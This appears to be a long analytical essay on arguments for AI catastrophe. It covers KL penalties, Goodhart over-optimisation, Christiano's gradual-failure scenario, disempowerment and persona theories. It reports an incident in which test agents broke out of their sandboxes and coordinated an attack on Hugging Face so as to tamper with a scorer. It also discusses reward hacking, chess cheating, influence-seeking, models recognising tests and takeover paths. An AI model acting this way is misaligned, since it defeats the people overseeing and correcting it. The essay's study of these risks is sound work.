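### How much a small divergence permits

Suppose a base model would take some disastrous action once in a billion opportunities. Training raises this to once in a hundred and scales down everything else in proportion. The divergence is

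0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.000000001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.999999999) ≈ 0.161 − 0.010 ≈ 0.15 nats

The action is now ten million times more likely. This change requires about the same KL divergence as biasing a fair coin to land heads 77 per cent of the time. With a limit of 10 nats, the model could take the action about half the time, and taking it every time would require 20.7 nats.

The formula uses only probabilities, not consequences, so it penalises a disastrous action no more than an equally unusual greeting. Closeness to ordinary behaviour therefore doesn't rule out rare catastrophic acts, but it gives no reason to expect them either. If the developers subtract β points of score per nat, the change raises the overall score only if the action scores at least 15β points more than ordinary behaviour, so something has to make the disaster score well.

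The penalty looks more effective against a long campaign than against a single act. If the base model gives a whole sequence of precise steps a probability of one in 10^500, raising that probability to one in a hundred incurs a penalty of more than 11 nats.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, give a reason to doubt even this protection. They accept that KL penalties keep very bad outcomes very unlikely if they are unlikely under the base model. As the arithmetic above shows, that may be little protection, because even a one-in-a-hundred chance of something irreversible is far too high. Their main concern is that the base model only imitates people. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the base model gives it a small probability because it can't rule the action out. An agent that copies the base model exactly then has zero divergence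 from the base model but infinite divergence from the people.

The theorem concerns an ideal imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how the people it copies behave and halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit needed to write it down. One hypothesis is that people will behave as they always have until some event E first occurs, and will then do whatever earns the most reward. Until E happens, no observation counts against this hypothesis. If stating it takes Δ more bits than stating the ordinary hypothesis, it keeps at least 2^−Δ times as much weight as the ordinary one. An agent can therefore wait for E and then pursue reward for a total penalty of roughly Δ bits, however long it continues.

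More training data barely helps, because there is always another simple event that has never happened before. As the data grows, the complexity of the simplest such event increases more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions after enormous amounts of driving.

When they trained a real language model with such a penalty, the agent did exploit the base model's tendency not to rule out simple behaviour. The outcome was bad, though not catastrophic. They propose replacing the imitator with one that asks for help when it is uncertain.

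E is the important part of the theorem for an argument meant to avoid unfamiliar conditions, because E is unprecedented. The agent stays within ordinary behaviour until E happens, and the guarantee fails only then. E may be only slightly novel, which makes the result worrying, but some novelty is necessary. The result also requires the agent to keep maximising the same reward after E, which the theorem assumes rather than proves.

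### From a flawed measure to loss of control

Maier and colleagues make the most explicit attempt to argue from Goodhart's law to a catastrophe. They begin by rejecting the common machine learning assumption that training produces a system which satisfies its objective. Training falls short of this because a model has limited capacity, learns from limited data and is found by an imperfect search. The objective also only approximates what the developers want. The trained system therefore almost certainly differs from the intended one.

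This is as true of a spam filter as of a superintelligence. To reach a more alarming conclusion, Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate in advance the point where further optimisation becomes harmful, since that would require a formal statement of the true goal. They call the strong form of Goodhart's law a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because the error can grow in any of the many directions that the measure leaves open. This is a reason for concern, but it doesn't prove that the strong form applies if nobody knows how the errors are distributed. The theorems also describe what happens as selection pressure increases without limit, whereas actual training stops at some point.

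The extinction conclusion depends on the last step, from worse behaviour to loss of control. A system can be in the strong regime, where more optimisation makes its behaviour worse, and still be under human control. In one of the best-known cases of Goodhart failure, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle through the same targets for points and never finished the race. It had heavily optimised a flawed measure, but it didn't resist being switched off.

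Maier and colleagues close the gap with two further premises, and acknowledge that their conclusion depends on them. The first is that the systems are agents. The second is that an agent with almost any goal has reason to stay in operation and gather resources. Because human oversight rules out some of the highest-scoring courses of action, they conclude that optimisation will systematically favour resistance to oversight.

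A system could come to resist oversight after deployment in two ways. The first is that resistance was rewarded during training, so the system learned it. Developers would then have had a chance to notice, although they might have missed it, and the habit would have to carry over from the controls in the training environment to everything governments and companies could do after deployment. The second is that resistance was never rewarded in training, but the system later works out that it would help. Either way, the argument still needs goal extrapolation, even though the Goodhart results strengthen Ngo and colleagues' point about imperfect rewards.

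Maier and colleagues recommend a principled limit on optimisation, such as stopping training early or restricting model size. Developers could accept that advice without accepting the extinction conclusion, since a limit also prevents less dramatic failures.

### Over-optimisation in practice

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton ran the classic experiment in 2022. Because nobody can measure true human preferences exactly, they used one reward function as the "real" goal and trained models against a simpler proxy for it. The proxy score kept rising, while the real score rose and then fell. Cohen and colleagues describe the curve as roughly quadratic. If d is the amount of optimisation, real reward is about ad − bd², which peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a/b. A developer who stops at the peak gains from optimising, and one who stops anywhere before d = a/b does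 no worse than by not optimising.

The fall seems to conflict with the finding that reward models are light-tailed, since light-tailed, independent error shouldn't make things worse. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the error isn't independent, and that features which earn undeserved scores also make the answers worse. If so, the experiment shows the harmful kind of error, though the harm in this setting is bad text.

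Later evidence comes mostly from agents that complete tasks, where the failure looks like cheating. Maier and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, were told to beat a chess program and often exploited flaws in the chess environment once they inferred that they couldn't win legally. The evaluation group METR detected many cases of cheating when it used AI to review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). By July 2026 METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

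OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also reports that during one training run, the company's agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code, inspected system settings and probed the limits of their tools. Training then reinforced this behaviour. This is a clear case of Goodhart failure inside the training distribution, and the run contributed to the model behind the most serious incident so far.

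### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Agents in the test broke out of their isolated environments and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Early reports said the agents were stealing answers, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found a more unusual motive.

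OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a program by using one specified flaw. The test's designers estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs couldn't be broken that way. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task. But they had read the paper describing the test, and they inferred from it that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the answer. They spent most of the following days looking for ways to deceive or tamper with this scorer, and the attack was part of that search.

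METR had AI agents sort the stated motives of 100 participants who joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven participants wanted access to the scorer or information about it, 89 wanted solutions or other agents' records, and 66 wanted credentials or shared infrastructure for general use. About 60 per cent mainly wanted to understand the scorer. The investigators had no time to check the sorting closely, and some categories overlap.

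In OpenAI's version of the test, the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. OpenAI writes that they did all of this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

### Score-seeking or an extrapolated goal

A critic of the classic argument can read this as ordinary cheating on a large scale. The model had learned in training that probing its surroundings leads to reward, and agents had been leaving each other messages during training since May. The test also gave them an incentive to cheat, since OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed. In a forum thread on the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one commenter calls impossible tasks a standard way to produce this behaviour and wants the test withdrawn. On this reading, the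 agents wanted what training had taught them to want, in an environment much like the one they were trained in.

That explains the agents' motive better than their conduct. They attacked a working company over several days, in large teams that divided up the labour, which is very different from looking for hidden files. The behaviour earned no points, and the agents were trying to satisfy a check that they had only inferred. Some gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn about the scorer. Habits rewarded in training would not be enough to produce this. The agents' written reasoning shows them working out what would help under conditions they had just discovered. Another commenter in the thread describes them as reasoning backwards from the dull goal of passing the task, without caring what the people who set it wanted.

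The behaviour is probably best described as pursuing a goal learned inside the training distribution, and doing so competently a moderate distance outside it. That counts heavily against the strong version of the interpolation objection, according to which models produce only junk there. But there is little evidence about what caused the behaviour. OpenAI left the question of how it arose in training out of METR's investigation, and says only that the reinforced cheating may have contributed. METR couldn't run the main model, and to analyse the records it relied on a model that had taken part in the attack.

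The incident also lacked several things that extinction would require. The goal was small and bounded. Agents seldom tried to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer, and a few refused to take part. OpenAI had switched off safeguards that it uses in its products. In later tests, the instructions and software used for ChatGPT could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and OpenAI began shutting down the test on 19 July, after agents had gained control of one of its research clusters. The failure was serious, and OpenAI staff had seen some of the warning signs in May, but its victims could still correct it.

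Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, is much more pessimistic. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), written in a personal capacity, Cotra judges that the incident was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. Another jump of the same size might lead agents to keep a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company, bring newer models into it and eventually control the company's research. The agents weren't trying hard to hide from people, but Cotra thinks they easily could have. Cotra may well be right about their abilities, but the forecast also depends on their goals becoming more ambitious and longer-lasting, and it isn't obvious that a desire to pass a test would grow into such goals.

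### When optimisation moves the world

A measure is trustworthy only in conditions where somebody has checked it. KL penalties are meant to keep a model within those conditions, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell guarantee improvement only near the present state of the world. Strong optimisation tends to move further away, because undeserved high scores are easiest to find where nobody has looked for errors and because a powerful system changes its surroundings. A recommendation system, for example, changes its users' tastes and then learns from the changed users. Maier and colleagues discuss this effect, called performativity, but leave it out of their main argument because the research is too preliminary.

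The Goodhart route has one advantage over the classic argument here, because it requires only the measure to extrapolate. A company can retrain its system as the world changes, so that the system never operates far from its latest training, even while conditions move away from those in which people chose the measure. Christiano's account of a whole society steering by such measures relies on this possibility.

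The advantage doesn't extend to a sudden catastrophe. Retraining depends on experience, and outside a simulation no system can practise defeating humanity and then start again. A system that defeated humanity would be doing so for the first time, in a world its own actions had made unfamiliar and where nobody had checked the measure. To succeed, it would need goal extrapolation, the premise this argument was meant to avoid.

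## Many small failures and permanent loss of control

A society could also lose control bit by bit, to thousands of systems that each pursue a poor measure and never attempt a takeover. This version of the Goodhart route requires much less of any single system, but it is hard to show that the loss would be permanent or that it would kill anyone.

### Steering by what people can count

The best-known account, *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), describes an AI catastrophe in two parts. Christiano thinks such a catastrophe probably won't involve a malicious machine that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone. The first part of his account starts from a limit on trial and error.

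Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and keep whatever works. Helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice is harder, because no quick experiment shows whether her victory would lead to the kind of society he wants. Similarly, police can reduce reported crime more easily than actual crime, and people can increase their wealth on paper more easily than their real control over resources.

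Institutions already favour goals that they can measure over short periods. Machine learning strengthens this tendency because it can search huge numbers of strategies for those that raise the score. Christiano expects that as this search improves, better scores will stop reflecting progress on the goals they were meant to measure. In his scenario, companies that once made money by serving customers make it by manipulating them and capturing regulators. Police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them and hiding their own failures. When shareholders try to use their profits to change the world, their advisers only convince them that they have succeeded.

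At first people notice such problems and respond by improving their measures and banning the worst kinds of manipulation. As the systems grow more complex, people can't work out the fixes unaided, so they hand the work to machines that also learn by trial and error against some measurable target. Eventually, millions of systems pursuing simple goals resist any attempt at large reform. A country that slows down on its own falls behind economically and militarily.

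In Christiano's scenario, there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People do get richer for a while, and the growing influence of AI systems looks much like ordinary corporate lobbying. Christiano grants that people would have legitimate disagreements about whether the purposes these systems serve are much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. By the end, humans have lost any real ability to influence where their society is going.

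In this part of the story, humanity is permanently disempowered but not killed. Christiano even imagines people spreading through the stars, with today's human values as one rather weak force among many.

This scenario barely relies on goal extrapolation, because a system that eventually helps block a major reform will have had years of practice on minor ones. If a campaign against an inspection rule raises profits, training reinforces whatever produced the campaign, and the next campaign only has to be slightly more ambitious.

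However, slow change also gives people many chances to intervene. Christiano argues that they would miss all of them because their ability to notice and repair the damage would deteriorate as the damage grew. That could happen, but societies have often fixed problems very late. Governments got rid of leaded petrol even after it had poisoned people for most of a century while a profitable industry defended it. Unlike reformers in Christiano's scenario, though, the people who opposed leaded petrol didn't depend on the industry's products to think and communicate.

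### Systems that seek influence

In the second part, some of the systems seek influence. Training tries out an enormous number of ways of thinking and keeps those that score well. An influence-seeking system will score well too, because it gains people's trust by doing its job convincingly.

Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. They might be common, because influence is useful for many different goals and only a narrow range of goals would match the intended one. But training changes systems gradually, so a system might acquire roughly the right goal before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. If it still understands the goal imperfectly when it becomes that sophisticated, though, slightly more influence-seeking could raise its score as much as slightly better understanding would. Christiano finds it very plausible that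 influence-seekers would appear by default. He thinks it possible, though less likely, that they would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

Rewarding systems that seem harmless could make matters worse, because seeming harmless then becomes the best way to gain influence. If the systems can outthink people, people will need other AI systems to police them, and those could also learn to seem harmless in order to gain influence.

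While institutions are strong, influence-seekers mostly make themselves useful, apart from an occasional scandal such as an automated company that takes people's money and disappears. Eventually, society depends on automation so heavily that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. The systems then have more to gain from holding power after a collapse than from continuing to cooperate. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack sets off the first failures, which push other systems further from the conditions they were trained in. Afterwards, people probably can't get rid of the capable influence-seekers that remain. Christiano also describes a quiet version, in which automated forces ignore an order from military leaders.

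Unlike the first part, this one needs goal extrapolation. The systems behave well as long as that serves them, then competently pursue influence in a situation that has never arisen before. A later reviewer of the essay recognised this as the classic argument's scenario of AI turning against people, except that it happens piecemeal across many systems.

The premise also explains why the damage would last. Survivors can repair or replace machines that have broken down, but they may be unable to remove machines that resist it.

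### Whether this would end humanity

Ngo and colleagues cite Christiano's story when they discuss a gradual loss of control, and they call the result an existential threat. In February 2024, a critic from the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that surveys public awareness of such dangers, disputed this on the forum LessWrong. The critic gave the two parts of the story together a less than 0.1 per cent chance of leading to an existential catastrophe.

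According to the critic, systems that break down in random directions wouldn't cause human extinction. Some isolated peoples need nothing from the rest of the world to survive. Billions of others use little advanced technology, and low-tech farming and transport could serve as a fallback. An unrecoverable collapse is almost as hard to bring about, since the world recovered from the fall of Rome in about a thousand years. A permanent dystopia would require much coordination and working machinery, which a wave of failures wouldn't provide.

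The critic gave four more specific reasons:

1. Each AI is weak alone. If many AIs could each take over the world, the first slight conflict over resources would lead to a takeover long before Christiano's story could unfold. The story therefore has to be about AIs that fall well short of this.
2. Each AI runs only a small share of the world, probably less than 1 per cent.
3. Their goals differ. An AI that works for an American advertising company has no general reason to increase the influence of one that works for the Chinese military. Failures would happen separately and pull in different directions.
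4. They enter service years apart. Organisations adopt AI gradually, probably over decades, so lawsuits, regulation and better designs can follow each failure.

On this view, the right response is ordinary regulation of how people use AI. If an automated company consumed so much oxygen that people suffered, the public would protest and governments would step in. The critic also thought that progress on technical alignment might increase the danger, because nobody would put an AI in a powerful position until it reliably did what they wanted. But the systems in the first part of the story would meet that standard, since they produce exactly the numbers their owners ask for.

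One commenter replied that the four reasons have almost no bearing on the danger. The commenter argued that species usually die out because a more powerful species changes their surroundings while doing something else, and expected AIs to do the same to people who could no longer prevent it. In this view, protests would restrain the company only in the early years. Later, AIs with different goals would negotiate with one another over questions about oxygen, and human opinion would matter only if some of those AIs cared about it.

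Arithmetic supports this reply. If 200 AIs each hold 0.5% of the world's power, humans hold none, even though every AI satisfies the critic's second condition.

Another commenter doubted that different goals would stop AIs from coordinating. People also have different goals, yet they coordinate whenever they can gain from trade. AIs trained to cooperate should find even more opportunities, including deals between the advertising system and the military one. Even rival AIs might make deals that exclude humans. In a related discussion, a participant pointed out that European powers fought one another and still reached agreements at the expense of their native allies.

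The critic replied that AIs would work together only when it served their separate goals. If one group tried to seize power, most people and many other AIs would have reason to resist. The critic considered a deliberate takeover by a coalition of AIs a real danger, and compared it to Rome's reliance on frontier tribes that eventually invaded the empire. But the critic thought this was a different scenario from Christiano's, and less likely than a takeover by a single AI.

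A third commenter put the chance of human extinction at about 90 per cent, arguing that powerful optimisers that greatly change the world and don't care about humans will generally wipe them out. Much of the gap between 90 and 0.1 per cent comes from different starting assumptions. The commenter seems to assume that such optimisers already dominate the world, while the critic had in mind AIs too weak to take over and doubted that people would ever let them become dominant.

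After reading the replies, the critic conceded that the AIs in Christiano's story could cause human extinction, deliberately or as a side effect, if they all worked together. These AIs seemed more powerful than the critic had assumed, since they were already superhuman and serving as heads of state and chief executives. The critic still thought extinction unlikely but was less confident about setting an upper limit on its probability, so the figure of 0.1 per cent is no longer very reliable.

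The critic's remaining defence relied on a balance of power. People would employ an AI chief executive, but also an AI journalist to criticise it and an AI official to regulate it. This works only if the journalist cares about informing its readers, and in the first part of Christiano's story it would instead be working to increase its audience or some other score. A balance of power among AIs protects people only if developers have aligned at least a few of the powerful ones well enough that they are on people's side.

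A better reason to doubt that the first part ends in extinction is that deaths are among the easiest things to count. One commenter suggested that humanity might survive because society can measure whether a minimum number of people are alive, though they might live badly. A system could falsify the figures, much as the police in Christiano's scenario create a false sense of security. But to hide the disappearance of whole populations, it would have to deceive the survivors about their own families and neighbours.

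The same commenter thought that a lastingly bad society should count as an existential catastrophe. The critic objected that this would stretch the term to cover everything wrong with the world. That objection is too dismissive, since Ord's definition includes an unrecoverable dystopia. The first part of Christiano's story could end in one, but it gives little reason to expect that everyone will die.

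### Failures that happen together

Part of the dispute depends on whether failures are correlated, meaning that they tend to occur together. Suppose a country relies on 100 automated systems, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing in any given week. If the failures are independent, the chance that 20 or more will occur in the same week is about one in 40 billion billion. If half of each system's risk instead comes from a flaw they all share, each system still has about a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given week, but all 100 fail together roughly once every four years.

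Shared software is the simplest reason to expect failures to be correlated. A participant in another discussion thought it quite likely that copies of one AI would fill millions of jobs, and copies have the same faults. The critic's fourth reason looks weak in that case, because a company can replace the model behind all its services in a day. But even if the copies broke down together and killed a great many people, the survivors could recover by switching them off and restoring an earlier version, as long as they could manage without the AI in the meantime.

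Shared incentives can also cause AIs to fail together. Depositors in a bank run don't conspire, and they may have nothing else in common, but each withdraws money because the others' withdrawals make it risky to wait. Influence-seeking AIs could similarly abandon their duties together once each recognised that existing institutions were about to fail. This is an answer to the critic's claim that AIs with different goals would fail separately. Such a failure would also be much harder to undo than a breakdown, because the AIs would try to keep what they had gained. But this argument relies on goal extrapolation, because the AIs would need to recognise an unprecedented opportunity and exploit it competently.

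The attack on Hugging Face showed that hundreds of agents can act together even though their developer meant to keep them apart. But they all came from one company and were taking the same test, so the incident is weak evidence that AIs with different owners and purposes would act together.

Correction also depends on warnings. Christiano points out that a society that deals well with small failures may never experience a medium-sized one, and so may not agree to expensive precautions in time. The critic expected nearly everyone to be aware of the danger before it became serious, and cited a ban on smartphones during lessons in Dutch secondary schools as an example of governments restricting a technology when they want to. A commenter was less hopeful because societies had responded ineffectively to polarisation on social media and to automated spam.

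### Damage that accumulates

Some philosophers have argued that AI could do permanent damage without a takeover. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a decisive catastrophe, which a superintelligent AI causes abruptly, with an accumulative one, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further event causes a collapse it can't recover from. She compares these disruptions to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together can change the climate irreversibly.

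Her main example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth, and fake content has made rational public debate nearly impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Financial markets collapse and people riot. Disinformation makes it harder to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

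Kasirzadeh argues that the damage might be irreversible because society becomes less able to correct itself as disruptions accumulate, so each new one is more likely to make things worse. She also considers the objection that past collapses of civilisations did not cause extinction and were recoverable. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19 as an example of how quickly a local crisis can become global.

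A simple model shows how the loss of self-correction could work. Let D be the share of society's essential systems that are out of order. Suppose new shocks disable 6.4 per cent of the total each year. Repairs depend both on how much is broken and on how much still works to do the repairing, so they restore 0.4 × D × (1 − D) each year. The damage then changes at the rate

dD/dt = 0.064 − 0.4 × D × (1 − D)

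If damage (D) starts at zero, it rises to 20 per cent and stays there. If a disaster pushes it to 70 per cent, it falls back to 20. But above 80 per cent, repairs can't keep up with new shocks, and damage grows until nothing works. Kasirzadeh's triggering event would push society past a threshold of this kind.

But the damage grows only while the shocks continue. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, many of the shocks come from AI systems, which need electricity, chips and networks. If the collapse disables these systems and the shocks stop, the damage in the model falls from 95 per cent to 5 per cent in about 15 years. The figures are arbitrary and a real recovery might take centuries, but the collapse would not be permanent.

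Interconnectedness explains how far a collapse spreads, but a widespread collapse need not be permanent. COVID-19 disrupted almost every country, yet the world economy recovered. A better reason to expect a slow recovery is that a worldwide collapse would leave no unharmed countries to help with rebuilding. The degree of interconnection in the 2040 scenario is also uncertain, because Kasirzadeh also imagines the world economy splitting into American and Chinese blocs with separate technology and finance.

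So she argues that resilience would be lost but largely assumes that the collapse would be permanent. She acknowledges that the hypothesis needs further testing with simulations. The scenario also doesn't explain how everyone would die. Engineered pathogens might come closest, but they are only a background danger and play no part in the final collapse.

### Crises that make one another worse

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) sets the classic premise aside more explicitly. Bales assumes that for the next few decades no single actor dominates the world, people can keep up with events at least with the help of AI tools, and nobody builds an agent with insatiable goals. Bales aims only to show that catastrophe would still be plausible enough to investigate, much as NASA studies how a mission might fail without predicting that it will.

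In the model, AI causes many different harms, including cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and greater inequality. These harms make one another much worse, and together they cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

Bales supports the middle step by describing how some harms weaken society's response to the others. Unemployment and inequality lead to unrest, which weakens the state. Repeated emergencies exhaust institutions, as when COVID-19 left British health services with little spare capacity. Rich people can pay for private hospitals and gated communities, so those with the most power have less reason to act. Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what the problems are.

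From there, Bales sees several possible routes to catastrophe. A few people, companies or states could gain most of the benefits of AI and use surveillance and automated armies to hold on to power. Or people could hand one decision after another to AIs because groups that refuse to delegate lose to those that do. AIs would then make society's central decisions while competing to serve the narrow interests of different groups or pursuing poor measures such as GDP.

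Neither route is necessarily permanent. Concentrated power or rule by competing AIs destroys humanity's potential if it persists in the long term. Bales argues that people might fail to regain control because elites may benefit from the situation, any group that gives up AI risks losing to its rivals, and people who have lost their skills may struggle to work out what has gone wrong. These are good reasons to expect a long period of trouble, but for it to be permanent, something would have to prevent recovery even after elites had fallen out with each other and technologies had changed. An automated army that no later movement could defeat might prevent it, but the argument doesn't establish that any regime could keep such an army loyal indefinitely.

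Bales also considers an AI takeover. A society in crisis might already have given AI systems most of the power, so a less capable system could seize the rest at less risk to itself, and people would be less able to organise against it. The loss of control could last because the AIs would defend their position. But this route again assumes AI that seeks power, and Bales acknowledges that it strengthens existing arguments for takeover without providing an independent one. Bales adds in a note that a weakened society would also be more vulnerable to pandemics, nuclear war and new weapons. Those threats could bring the model's outcome closer to extinction, but each would need its own argument.

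### When people are no longer needed

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, explains more clearly how the loss of control could become permanent. It starts from large institutions' need for people. States depend on taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies depend on workers and customers. Culture needs people to create it and pass it on. This dependence gives people influence even where they have no vote, since they can strike, emigrate or refuse to fight.

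If AI can do all the work that companies and governments need people for, they no longer depend on people. Voting and consumer choice may formally continue but matter less and less. Changes in one area also encourage changes in the others. For instance, companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence governments, and governments that no longer need the public can change the law in favour of those companies. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss of human influence could become effectively irreversible even if no AI plans a takeover, and they count permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe.

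"Gradual Disempowerment" gives a reason to expect the loss of control to be permanent. People can often reverse a bad arrangement by withholding something it needs from them, such as labor or taxes. If AI makes their contributions unnecessary, they lose both control and this way of regaining it. Governments that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, because they rely less on taxpayers and can more easily ignore them. But they still need soldiers and police, and some have fallen when those forces changed sides, which could not happen under full automation.

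The argument is weaker if AIs do what their owners ask. Owners could then have their AIs explain what was going wrong and help them reverse it. If only a few people owned the AIs, most of humanity might lose its influence, but those few would keep theirs, and the danger would come from human rulers.

Competition is the usual explanation for why even people with obedient machines would keep giving up control. A company or country that insists on human decisions may lose to one that doesn't. But a world government could restrain competition by banning the practices that give an advantage, and a group of states might do the same through a strong enough agreement. Anyone who calls the loss irreversible is therefore predicting that no such restraint will ever succeed. That may be right, since rivals distrust one another and the advantages could be enormous, but the replacement of human labour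 doesn't prove it.

People also disagree about how bad a world shaped by competition would be. The most pessimistic view is that competition forces AIs to drop every value that doesn't help them gain resources, until they are all identical maximisers of power. The AI researcher Beren Millidge questions this in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), using bacteria and plankton as examples of life under extreme competition. Ocean conditions are much the same over vast areas, so on the pessimistic view one kind of plankton should have displaced the rest, yet thousands of species exist.

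A LessWrong commenter on *when does competition lead to recognisable values* agreed that a society of machines might develop something like trust, affection and play, but saw no good reason to be confident that humans would be included. The commenter wrote that corporations also have reputations and keep agreements, but a world that contained only corporations would be dead. Millidge's examples are a reason to expect variety among the AIs that win, but that variety wouldn't give people back control.

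## Imitation: dangerous characters learned from human text

A model might acquire a dangerous character just by learning to imitate its training text, some of which is about machines that turn against their makers. This could happen before the model is trained with rewards, and even if the later rewards are flawless.

### How predicting text produces characters

A model needs some arithmetic to predict the next line of a worked multiplication, and some grasp of the characters to predict the next line of a story. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. A plausible continuation depends on what he wants and what she doesn't know. The paper uses the term "personas" for the characters that a model learns to simulate.

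A model at this stage will already answer questions when they appear in a written conversation with a helpful assistant, because a helpful answer is the most likely continuation. According to Marks and colleagues, the fine-tuning that follows, called post-training, mostly determines what kind of character the assistant is, drawing on personalities the model could already simulate.

The selection resembles inference from evidence. If training reinforces a response y to a request x, the weight on each possible character c becomes

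P(c | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, c) × P(c)

so characters who would probably have given that response gain weight. Imagine a model that starts with 99 per cent on an honest programmer, who leaves a security hole in one program out of 50, and 1 per cent on a malicious programmer, who leaves one in every second program. After one insecure program the malicious programmer's share is 20 per cent, and after three it is over 99 per cent. Real training adjusts a network in small steps and doesn't perform this calculation, but the results can look as if it did. A model that researchers trained to use archaic names for birds also began to state that the United States had 38 states, as it did in the 1880s.

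The formula can also explain why a remedy called inoculation prompting works. The remedy adds a request for insecure code to the training examples. An honest programmer will write insecure code if the user asks for it, so the examples no longer favour the malicious programmer over the honest one. Models trained this way learned to write the code without becoming generally bad.

These characters also draw on fiction about AI. In one test, researchers asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other assistants and wrote the start of its private reasoning themselves, half a sentence about hiding a secret goal. The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in its post-training encouraged an interest in paperclips, which are a stock example in stories of AI takeover. Because the researchers supplied the idea of a secret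 goal, the test is evidence about which fictional villain the model draws on when prompted this way, not evidence that it had a hidden goal.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. At one extreme, the model just simulates the character, and the only aims are the character's. At the other, the model has its own aims and plays the assistant because that serves them. In that case the danger is the classic one, and training a nicer character may not remove it.

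### Amodei's argument

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, rests much of a case for existential risk on this picture in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026. He asks readers to imagine 50 million people in a data centre, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to act ten times as fast as everyone outside. He thinks they would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if they chose to, so the question is whether they would. (He treats the danger of people giving them bad orders separately.)

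Amodei doesn't accept that AI will simply do as its makers ask, since models in tests have already lied, schemed and blackmailed fictional employees. He also rejects the opposite claim, that training makes power-seeking inevitable. The usual argument for that claim is that training on many different tasks would teach a model that power helps with almost any goal, as Bostrom argued. Amodei thinks people have mistaken this vague argument about incentives for a proof. It assumes that a model pursues one narrow goal with perfect consistency, whereas the models his company has studied inherit a vast range of humanlike motives from their training text. Post-training can also teach a model how to go about a task, so it doesn't have to work out its methods from the goal alone.

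In place of inevitability he offers what he calls a "more moderate and more robust" version:

1. Models are unpredictable and develop many kinds of unwanted behaviour, for many reasons.
2. Some of this behaviour will be "coherent, focused, and persistent", and more of it will be as models learn to complete longer tasks.
3. Some of it will also be destructive, at first to individuals and perhaps eventually to humanity as a whole.

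His examples are deliberately strange. A model that has read many stories about AI rebellion might come to expect itself to rebel. One that has read moral philosophy might decide that humanity deserves to die for how it treats animals. Another might conclude that it is in a video game where the goal is to eliminate the other players, or develop a personality that would count as paranoid or violent in a person. Even power-seeking could come from personality, as in people who enjoy being evil masterminds more than they enjoy achieving their goals.

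These examples reach extinction in fewer steps than the classic argument. Bostrom's machine kills people because it uses up what they need. Several of Amodei's characters kill people on purpose, so there is no need to show that a machine indifferent to humans would end up killing them.

The argument depends mostly on the second step, though. A model that turns paranoid for one conversation is a nuisance, but to wipe out humanity it would have to keep the same purpose for a long time, across many copies, while people tried to stop it. That premise is very close to goal extrapolation, and Amodei himself writes that models might "extrapolate" moral ideas to extremes. He does loosen the premise in one way. Novels describe machines seizing power, so a model with a chance to seize it would be in a situation that its training text described, even though it had never been in one. Yudkowsky and Steven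 Byrnes (in *Why We Should Expect Ruthless Sociopath ASI*) hold that the danger of extinction comes from ruthless pursuit of goals and that odd personalities are irrelevant to it.

Amodei also claims less than Bostrom did. He disagrees that misalignment is inevitable, "or even probable, from first principles", and he thinks humanity's odds are good if it acts carefully. He doesn't estimate how often unwanted behaviour is coherent or how often coherent behaviour is murderous, and his argument would be the same if the combined probability were one in a million. The argument is a good reason to spend money on precautions, which is what he uses it for, but by his own account it can't replace the claim that catastrophe is the default.

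He gives two more reasons why people might not get a second chance. Companies test their models before release, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of its tests as tests, and a model behaved worse when researchers altered it internally so that it no longer recognised that it was being tested. He also doubts that other AIs would restrain a dangerous one, since models with similar training may fail together.

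### The case that imitation is safe

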